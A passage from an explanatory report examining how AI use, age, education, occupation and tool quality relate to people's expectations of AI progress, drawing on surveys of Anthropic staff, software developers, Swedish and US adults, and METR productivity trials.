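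Access to unreleased models explains the Nobel gap less well. If those models had given staff a very different picture of AI, staff would probably have rated its present abilities much higher than the public did, but they didn't. They may instead have better information about how quickly AI is improving. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, who said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. Their work has changed quickly since then, which gives them a reason to expect rapid progress even if they agree with outsiders about AI's present abilities.

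Staff also have a financial stake in AI progress, which could make confident forecasts more comfortable to hold but does not explain the whole pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. A valuation like that depends on AI doing a great deal of work in the future, so employees who own shares have a motive to believe that it will. But the same motive should lead them to overrate today's models, and there is little sign that they do. A forecast of unemployment above 12% is also unflattering to their own product.

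Self-selection fits the pattern. Nolan writes that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who expected AI to transform the world within a decade had a much stronger reason to apply for a job there than people who expected it to stall. Employees might therefore have arrived with high forecasts and then learned the same facts about current AI as everyone else. Experts who weren't selected this way seem to make more modest forecasts, since Gizmodo reported that the average expert expects slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

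Current staff may answer as they do because they know more about the trend, or because people who already held those views chose to work at Anthropic. One poll can't separate these explanations. Anthropic could learn more by asking people for their forecasts when they accept a job and again a year later. If new employees already gave answers like those of their future colleagues, selection would be the main cause. The type of work probably explains much of the gap over people's own jobs, while a mix of selection and knowledge of the trend probably explains most of the gap over the Nobel question. Either way, the 52 points can't be taken as the effect of working with AI.

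### Technical workers outside AI companies

Most people in technology don't work for an AI company. Surveys have found for years that people with a technical background view AI more favourably than others do. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a survey of 2,000 US adults from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Overall, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was 58% among people with computer science or programming experience and 31% among everyone else.

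Based on these figures, over a third of the sample had such experience, far more than the share of Americans who work in technology, so the category must have included many people who had taken a course or written a little code. Men, college graduates and people with high incomes were also more supportive, and they are more likely to have learned to program. Technical knowledge therefore does not explain the whole 27-point gap.

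Zhang and Dafoe also asked about AI that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Support for developing it was lower in both groups, at 45% among people with technical experience and 23% among those without, but the gap was nearly as wide. Both questions were about what people wanted, and a programmer could support building such a system because she thought it was a century away and harmless to work on. The survey is good evidence that people with technical experience were more favourable to AI before chatbots became common, but these answers do not show that they expected faster progress.

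More recent surveys of software developers find both heavy use of AI and considerable distrust of it. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys developers every year, and more than 49,000 took part in 2025. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

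Reluctant newcomers to AI, whose employers may have told them to use it, can account for only part of the fall in trust. The share of developers using or planning to use AI rose by eight points, while the share who distrust it rose by 15. Even if every newcomer distrusted AI, distrust must also have grown among other developers, unless the survey's respondents were very different in the two years.

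The AI Economy's *Developers Are Embracing AI* gives some of the reasons. In the 2025 survey, 45% of respondents complained that correcting AI-generated code takes a lot of time. About 75% gave distrust of AI's answers as a reason they would still ask another person for help. This is higher than the 46% who distrusted AI's accuracy in general, presumably because even developers who usually trust AI sometimes get an answer that looks wrong.

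Among developers who already use AI, the more frequent users seem to trust it more. In a smaller survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked developers what stops them from learning with AI. Lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier for both weekly and daily users, but 47% of weekly users named it, compared with 38% of daily users. Developers who trust AI may use it more, or daily practice may teach them which answers to rely on. Among developers surveyed at the same time, more use goes with more trust, but between 2024 and 2025 use rose as trust fell. A pollster with only one of these results could easily be wrong about the other.

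Stack Overflow has an interest in the subject because chatbots compete with its website. Developers who still visit the site may also be more sceptical of AI than those who have left. Its 2026 results will be hard to compare with earlier ones. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* explains that the 2026 survey asked whether people currently use AI tools or agents at work, and no longer asked whether they were developers by profession, so a change in the share of professional developers using AI between 2025 and 2026 could come partly from the changed questions.

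Developers can distrust what AI systems produce today and still expect substantial progress. A developer who finds three errors in an AI system's code has good reason to distrust it, but she may also remember that last year's system could not have written the program at all. Survey questions about trust don't measure her awareness of that improvement. To find out whether developers expect more progress than other people, researchers would have to ask them for dated predictions about tasks outside their own jobs, as Anthropic did with its Nobel question.

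Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* reports that developers did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, but the survey predates the spread of agents that can complete long programming tasks alone. Anthropic's more recent survey of 81,000 Claude users found more concern about displacement among people early in their careers and among those whose work is more exposed to AI, a group that includes many programmers.

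## How age and education relate to expectations

Younger and more educated people use AI more than others, but they don't consistently expect it to advance sooner. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the share of euro-area workers using AI on the job doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and that younger and more educated workers were still the most likely to use it.

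The idea that these groups also expect more from AI comes mostly from research on attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of that research, concludes that younger people are generally more accepting of AI, citing studies from the UK, Australia and Serbia. It also concludes that more educated people view AI more favourably, citing studies from Turkey and Spain. Attitudes don't show how fast people expect AI to advance, so researchers have to ask them to predict dates.

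### What Swedes expected in 2024

For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedish adults when they expected AI to transform society. They invited a random sample of 4,046 people and received 1,026 responses (25.4%) between June 24 and October 21, 2024. People who didn't answer the online survey received a paper copy, which helped to include those who rarely go online, but people interested in AI were probably still more likely to reply. AI has also advanced a great deal since the survey.

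Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes. If they said it would, they chose one of six periods for when, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The table groups these periods and shows how the chosen dates correlated with age, education and gender. A negative figure for age means older people gave earlier dates, while positive figures for education and gender mean more educated people and men gave later dates. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

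| Outcome | Within 10 years | Later | Never | Age | Education | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% | −0.13* | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
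| AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 24% | 66% | −0.19* | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Medical breakthroughs were the only development that most respondents expected. Among those who expected AI to do every job, the median forecast was 11 to 15 years, and fewer than one in five chose "more than 20 years". The question's wording may have discouraged others from predicting this. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for automating every occupation at 2116. A respondent who thought that a single occupation, such as priest, could not be automated might have answered "never" while expecting AI to do almost everything else. More people expected uncontrollable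 superintelligence than expected AI to do every job, which suggests that many took the jobs question very literally.

Fors Connolly and colleagues predicted that more educated people would give earlier dates, but neither education nor gender was significantly linked to the dates for any of the six outcomes. Contrary to the common claim, older people tended to give earlier dates for every outcome, though only two of these links were significant, and both were weak. Even for superintelligence, age accounted for less than 4% of the variation in dates.

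The correlations also leave out everyone who answered "never", which could produce a link with age where none exists. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old both think uncontrollable superintelligence is 60 years away. The younger one picks "more than 20 years", but the older one, who won't live to see it, picks "never" and is excluded. If many older people did this, the older people still included would mostly be those who expected superintelligence soon. Fors Connolly and colleagues don't break down the "never" answers to each question by age, so it is unclear whether this happened.

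People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14). If familiarity made people predict faster progress, their dates should have been earlier. But older people rated their knowledge lower, and roughly adjusting for age, using the published correlations, reduces the correlation to about 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

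Education mattered more for which outcomes people expected than for when they expected them. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into three groups by their combined answers to five of the questions, leaving out the one about all jobs:

- Optimists (47%) nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and 60% expected better living standards. About a fifth or fewer expected each of the three harms.
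- Ambivalents (42%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but between 65% and 70% expected each of the harms.
- Sceptics (11%) expected little of anything. Only a third expected medical breakthroughs.

With age, gender and self-rated knowledge held constant, Swedes with some post-secondary education had 2.6 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and 1.7 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. They were more likely to expect a better future, but did not necessarily expect more change. On average, ambivalents expected about three of the five outcomes, optimists two and sceptics fewer than one. Educated people were less common both in the group that expected the most change and in the group that expected the least, and these two differences probably come close to cancelling out.

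Age had no significant effect overall, but younger Swedes tended towards the ambivalent group, which expected more change and more harm. Men had 1.5 times the odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic.

IT-Branschen's *Swedes believe AI will make almost everything worse* reports a later survey in which Swedes expected AI to worsen unemployment, disinformation and trust in democracy. In 2024, only about four in ten expected a major rise in unemployment or a major decline in democracy. Swedes may have become more pessimistic, but "worsen" also covers much smaller changes than the "very large" ones in the 2024 survey.

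### Young Americans in 2026

Young adults in the US use chatbots heavily but have low hopes for AI. The table's figures on chatbot use and AI's expected effect on society over 20 years are from February and come from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The 20-year forecasts about jobs come from a June survey, which *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares with one from 2024.

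| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect a negative effect on society | Not sure of the effect | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 8% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 12% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 12% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 21% | 58% | 63% |

In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to predict job losses, although they were more than twice as likely to have used a chatbot. They have since caught up with that group, but are still no more likely than other working-age people to predict job losses. In May 2026, CBS News found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect fewer jobs. Neither poll suggests that young people expect the greatest impact on employment, though the two may divide people by age differently.

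Growing use doesn't explain the change since 2024 either. Chatbot use rose more among people aged 30 to 49 (about 20 points) than among those under 30 (11 points), but the share expecting fewer jobs rose less in the older group (eight points, compared with 12). Pew changed its question about use between the surveys, but it did so for every age group.

Young adults stand out in how they feel about the future. Only 14% of those under 30 expect AI to have a positive effect on society, while 73% expect fewer jobs, so most of the young people who predict job losses do not expect a positive effect overall. McClain and Park report that 55% of adults under 30 now feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 39% in 2024. A computing student who has watched a chatbot finish her coursework in a minute may expect companies to hire far fewer beginners, and the same experience may make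 her dislike the prospect.

Older people's uncertainty explains only part of the age difference in negative expectations. Among people who gave an opinion about AI's effect on society, about 52% of those under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 43% or 44% in each older group. Uncertainty explains more of the difference in expectations about AI's effect on people personally, because 29% of those aged 65 and over were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion on this question, about 42% of the youngest group and 39% of the oldest expected a negative effect.

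### Education and fears about work

More educated workers are more hopeful about what AI will do for them at work. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with about one in five with a high school education or less. Degree holders were also about twice as likely to use AI at work at least a few times a month.

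Polls differ on how age and education relate to fear of losing work to AI. ING's *AI monthly many still unconvinced of GenAI's relevance* finds that in the euro area, younger and more educated people use AI the most and are the most anxious about jobs. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), a European Commission survey found the greatest fear of displacement among younger, lower-income and less educated workers. The two agree on age but not on education. In the US, Konduparty reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, with little difference by age or education. Because that question covers the whole household, a retired teacher might say yes because of her son's job, which makes any link with her own age or schooling harder to detect.

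How education relates to worry about AI can also change within a year. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) used a panel of about 1,300 US household heads. In December 2024, none of the respondents with a doctorate worried about losing their job to AI. A year later 14% did, compared with 10% of workers overall. A panel of that size contains few people with doctorates, so the exact figure is unreliable, but worry also grew at nearly every other level of education.

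### Why age and education are poor substitutes for familiarity

Pollsters almost always record age and education, but both are too imprecise to substitute for a good measure of contact with AI. If a pollster assumed that every American under 50 uses chatbots and nobody older does, Pew's February figures imply that she would be wrong about roughly one person in three. Education is no better a proxy in the Swedish survey, where its correlation with self-rated knowledge of AI was only 0.19.

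Age and education also reflect factors other than AI use that affect expectations. Americans under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots at similar rates, with slightly more of the older group using them daily, but the younger group is nine percentage points more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Differences in chatbot use therefore don't fully explain how expectations vary with age.

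Career stage could explain some of that gap. A 20-year forecast covers half the working life of a 24-year-old looking for a first job, but mostly the retirement of a 60-year-old. The 24-year-old also lacks the experience and seniority that protect many people in their forties. News and conversation may matter too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. Young people who have never used a chatbot may still have read many posts about graduates who can't find work.

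Education largely determines the kind of job a person has. In the winter of 2025–26, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asked 2,632 employed adults whether AI was affecting their own job and career opportunities. The share who agreed minus the share who disagreed was +1 percentage point for people with postgraduate degrees and −35 for those with a high school education or less. The gap between industries was wider, from +7 in information, professional and business services to −41 in construction. The survey covered the present, but people who already see AI changing their work have more reason to expect further change.

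For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI gave an average of 21%, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. Among people who used AI at work, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2 percentage point higher probability. This comparison was between workers of similar age and education in the same broad occupation, so those factors don't account for the link between AI use and expected job loss.

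*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how positive people's expectations are, using Pew's August 2024 data. After adjusting for age, education, income and several other traits, it finds that people who used generative AI had about 1.7 times the odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years. Neither analysis shows that using AI caused the difference.

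The Economic Innovation Group surveyed over 1,500 US workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. After controlling for AI use, other personal traits and several beliefs, it found no detectable link between age or education and seeing AI as a threat to jobs in general or to the respondent's own career. Non-users, however, were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to jobs in general.

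But EIG's test could easily have missed real differences. It compared people aged 50 and over with everyone younger, so it would not have detected views held only by people in their twenties. It also controlled for whether respondents thought good jobs were hard to find. If young people worry about AI because they are struggling to find work, their worry would appear in the results as an effect of that belief, not of age.

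Seeing AI as a threat also differs from predicting how fast it will advance. The survey of AI researchers and the US public about subjective experience did ask for dates, and it found no significant link between age and those dates in either group after controlling for AI use. However, it could easily have missed a moderate link among the public.

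## How people judge AI from the tools they use

People who use AI see it succeed or fail at a few tasks, and from those they infer what it can do in general and how fast it is improving. Suppose Tom, who runs a café, asks a chatbot to rewrite his menu and plan next week's shifts. The menu is good, but the plan puts one waiter in two places on Friday night. Tom decides that AI is good with words and bad with numbers, so he won't use it for his tax return. But he remembers that the plan a chatbot made last year was much worse, so he expects AI to handle tax returns within a couple of years.

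Tom's forecast depends on how well he judged the two results, on whether AI's performance on menus and shifts is a good guide to its performance on tax returns, and on whether the improvement he noticed will continue. He could be wrong about any of these, and using AI more often would not necessarily correct the mistake.

### Judging whether AI helped

Tom can see that a waiter is booked twice. The time AI saves is much harder to see, because people usually do a piece of work only once, either with AI or without it.

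METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well experienced programmers judge AI's effect on their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before starting, the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

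Tasks took the developers 19% longer on average when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers had recorded the times themselves, and those records contradicted their impression of their speed. But tasks vary in difficulty, so nobody could have spotted the slowdown without comparing many of them. The developers' forecast was 43 points from the measured result, and taking part in the trial moved their estimate only four points closer. Outside experts who tried to predict the result were even further off, although they had not taken part and so could not have been misled by enjoying the tools during the trial.

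The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR started in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results of both trials. Negative numbers mean AI saved time, and the ranges are confidence intervals.

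| Estimate or measurement | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists, first trial | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts, first trial | −38% |
| Developers' forecast, first trial | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards, first trial | −20% |
| Measured, February–June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, ten developers from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
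| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both later ranges include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most, so AI probably saves more time than METR measured. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

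Selection also limits what the trial can show about familiarity, because the most enthusiastic users are the least willing to work without AI. They may be right about how much it helps them, but the trial can't check this if they don't take part.

People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first trial with one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Freelance developers in the Copilot trial wrote a basic web server 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%. The two groups' estimates, 20% in METR's trial and 35% in the Copilot trial, differed by 15 points, while the measured effects differed by 75. Two trials are too few to establish a pattern, but people may tend to report a plausible-sounding benefit that depends only loosely on what AI did for them.

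More recent self-reports are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median answers for how much more valuable AI made their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Work can speed up more than it gains in value because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might spend an hour instead of a week building an interactive dashboard they barely need.

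METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They know about the earlier trial, which may have made them more careful, though AI may also help less with their work. If the first explanation is right, evidence about how people misjudge AI lowered their estimates when using AI had not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from representative and the medians may be too high for technical workers in general.

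### Judging your own work with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* that people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their work with ChatGPT and judged it less accurately. The researchers had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for US law schools. The participants scored about three points higher than the norm for the test, but overestimated their own scores by about four. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, the real average was near 13, so the participants must have thought they had about 17 answers right.

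Because ChatGPT did much of the work, an estimate of 17 is partly a judgment of ChatGPT. Someone who fails to notice four wrong answers will think AI is better at logic than it is, and may base a forecast on that belief.

Aalto University, where some of the researchers work, quotes one of them, Robin Welsch, as suggesting that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. This is plausible, since someone can know how a language model predicts the next word and still not know which of its 20 answers are wrong. But if researchers measure literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge of AI, those who rate it generously may also rate their exam performance generously. This could link higher literacy to overrated performance even if knowledge did no harm. Testing people's knowledge would be less open to this problem.

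Fernandes and colleagues repeated the study with 452 people and offered money for accurate self-assessment, but participants still overestimated their scores. AI does not always make people overconfident, however. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared five groups totaling 704 people, who predicted their scores on a six-point final test. On average, the group without AI underestimated its score by 0.9 points and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.5, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. AI also made no significant difference to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

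The difficulty of the tests could explain why people overestimated their scores in one study and underestimated them in the other. People tend to overestimate performance on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones, with or without AI.

### Generalising from one task to another

Judging one AI answer correctly helps with forecasting only if it also helps people predict how AI will perform on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked them to reconsider. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 sets of test problems on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

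For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, they would learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from its answer about a television sitcom. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict which ones would. For random pairs, the small model predicted an average chance of 46% that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. People seem to learn more from AI's failures than from its successes, so one absurd mistake may affect Tom's opinion more than one good menu.

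Vafa and colleagues then used these predictions to test whether eight language models did well on the questions where people would expect them to. A more capable model is not always safer to rely on. Suppose one AI system can only add and subtract, while another can also solve some advanced problems but fails at many intermediate ones. Someone who sees the second system solve an advanced problem may trust it with the intermediate ones too. They could get more wrong answers than someone who uses the weaker system only for addition and subtraction.

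The results partly fit this worry. For a user who relies on AI whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 to 0.53 for the others. For a user who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, but its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the best score of 0.392, and the comparison relied on 500 sampled pairs of questions and a computer model of people's beliefs. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The individual failures are more convincing. For example, people who saw Llama 2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it would get a basic sum right, but it got the sum wrong.

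In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that one way people generalise about AI is to assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They measured the difficulty of 414 problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of adults who got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

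A group of 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems after trying each one themselves. They estimated around 90% for the easiest problems and around 65% for the hardest. Their estimates fell by about three points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of adults who failed a problem, though ChatGPT's real success rate hardly changed. The average estimate across all the problems was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but participants were poor at judging which problems ChatGPT was more likely to solve. A survey that asked only how good ChatGPT was at maths would have made them look well informed.

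The same assumption affected how people learned. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that the difference between the hardest and easiest problems they showed would be about 13 percentage points. Seeing it fail an easy problem also lowered expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, though this effect was smaller.

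Practice helps people judge when to use AI, but not everyone learns. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to AI or to a human, and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI system solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use AI only for the hard ones. When the system had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants learned that strategy and 34% ended up giving AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% learned the best strategy and 15% ended up giving AI every problem. Commercial chatbots are closer to the human-like version, and their users often never find out whether an answer was right.

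People also judge AI tools by the kind of mistakes they make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers were close to the question, such as advice on where to install a car seat for someone who had asked which one to buy. Others missed the question completely. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the closer ones, even though other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless and most of the chatbot's answers were good.

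These experiments tested much older systems, and current models would probably solve almost all of the school problems. The results are still useful as evidence about people, because AI's abilities remain uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capabilities. Someone who saw either model solve a very hard maths problem could easily assume it was ready to do an analyst's job.

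People may have become better at judging AI from the tools they use as they have used it more. Vafa and colleagues studied people in general, and they acknowledge that individuals may generalise differently and that their habits may change over time. But people don't always learn from contrary evidence. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to go together even after seeing that they didn't.

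The habit of ranking tasks by how hard they are for humans could also distort forecasts. A Nobel-level discovery is one of the hardest things a scientist can do, so people who rank tasks this way will expect AI to do ordinary office work long before it can make such a discovery. This may partly explain why most US adults don't expect AI to be capable of one by 2030.

### Free chatbots and the strongest tools

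Two people who use AI equally often may be judging very different products. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, made this argument in a widely discussed post, which *The AI Capability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) dates to April 9, 2026. Karpathy wrote that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and still judged AI by it. According to The Decoder's summary, he contrasted them with people who used the newest models for professional work in programming, maths and research, through coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. He thought the two groups were talking past each other.

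Paying for a better model closes only part of the gap, because AI has improved more at some kinds of work than at others. Vaughan attributes this to commercial incentives and to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. A computer can check whether code runs or a calculation is right, so it is easier to train a model on these tasks than on tasks like giving tactful advice. A novelist and a programmer with the same subscription could therefore disagree about how much AI has improved, and both could be right about their own work.

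Users may not know which model they are talking to. The programmer Simon Willison points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than users might expect. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended. Karpathy noted that it fumbled very simple questions while OpenAI's best coding agent could spend an hour reorganising a whole program.

The strongest tools also go out of date quickly. The Decoder names Claude Opus 4.6 as one of the latest models that Karpathy's second group was using in April. By November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) could compare it with a better model, Fable 5. METR randomly assigned participants one of the two models and gave them eight working hours to speed up a program for training AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a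 single task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But it shows that even a professional who knew the best tools in April could have an outdated view of what AI can do by autumn.

It is therefore well established that people using different tools see different abilities, but it is less clear whether this explains why they disagree about AI's future. In METR's survey of technical workers, people who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains than others. Claude users who used Claude Code for more of their sessions thought AI could do more of their work, now and in a year. Both results fit Karpathy's argument, but occupation could explain part of each, and the reported gains may be too high.

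Surveys that measure only how often people use AI can't separate the effect of frequent use from the effect of better tools. Platformer argues that daily users are more likely to pay for the best models, while others rely on whatever basic tool comes with their email account. It cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, in which 92% of daily users reported being more productive than their peers. Some of these daily users may have gained from practice and others from better tools.

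Anthropic's staff have better tools than the US public but largely agree with it about what AI can already do, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. METR's pilot suggests an easy way to test the argument directly. The pilot assigned models at random, so a larger version could ask participants for a few dated forecasts before and after they used the models. If people with the stronger model raised their forecasts more, neither their occupation nor their earlier enthusiasm could explain the difference.

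### Projecting the next improvement

Experienced users have one clear advantage in forecasting AI progress. They can compare several generations of AI, while someone who tried a chatbot once has no trend to extend. Willison (2026) wrote in January that models released the previous November had made many harder programming problems solvable, a change that only someone already attempting such problems would notice.

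People who see a trend do not necessarily expect it to continue at the same pace. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. By these figures, the multiplier grew by about half in one year, but respondents expected it to grow by only a quarter in the next. The 2025 figure relies on memory, and METR's first trial suggests it may be too high. If so, the multiplier grew even faster over the past year, and the expected slowdown is larger.

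People can also mistake a change of product for progress in AI. If Tom's accountant sets him up with a paid agent, his shift plans may suddenly improve, and he could conclude that AI is advancing very quickly, even if the agent has been on sale for a year. His sister, who only uses a voice assistant that runs on an old model, could hear the same mistakes for two years and conclude that progress has stopped.

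## Whether AI use makes people more hopeful or more worried

People who expect AI to advance quickly may look forward to it or dread it. Suppose two colleagues at an insurance company start using the same chatbot, and both come to expect that AI will soon handle most claims. One hopes this will lead to a four-day week, while the other worries about losing her job. To see how AI use relates to people's outlook, it helps to measure how much change they expect separately from whether they think it will be good or bad.

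### Where users and non-users stand on the two scales

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives separate results for three groups of US adults, based on how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month: non-users (not at all), light users (at most "a few times") and heavy users ("many times" or "almost every day"). Respondents chose from five answers ranging from "very positive" to "very negative".

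Adding the "very positive" and "very negative" answers together gives a rough measure of how much change people expected, since both describe a strong effect. People were not asked this directly. The figures are from June and July 2026, except those on medical research, which are from February and March.

| Expected impact over the next 10 years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
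| Positive for the US | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Very positive or very negative for the US | 36% | 25% | 29% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Very negative for jobs | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Negative for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country, but they were no more likely to expect a strong effect (the seven-point difference in the third row is within the margin of error). This measure leaves out the middle answer, though, and people who chose it may still expect large changes. Because 37% of heavy users chose it, compared with 22% of non-users, heavy users may expect more change than the table suggests. They clearly expected more than non-users in medical research, where 41% of heavy users and 14% of non-users expected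 a very positive impact.

About the same share of each group expected AI to be bad for jobs. Hartley and colleagues similarly found that US workers put their own chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it at work.

Annenberg's February and March figures show no clear link between AI use and worry about losing one's own job to AI. Among people with jobs, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried, but only about 110 non-users had jobs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. When people without jobs are included, heavy users were slightly more worried than non-users (31% compared with 26%), because 43% of non-users had no job, compared with 26% of heavy users.

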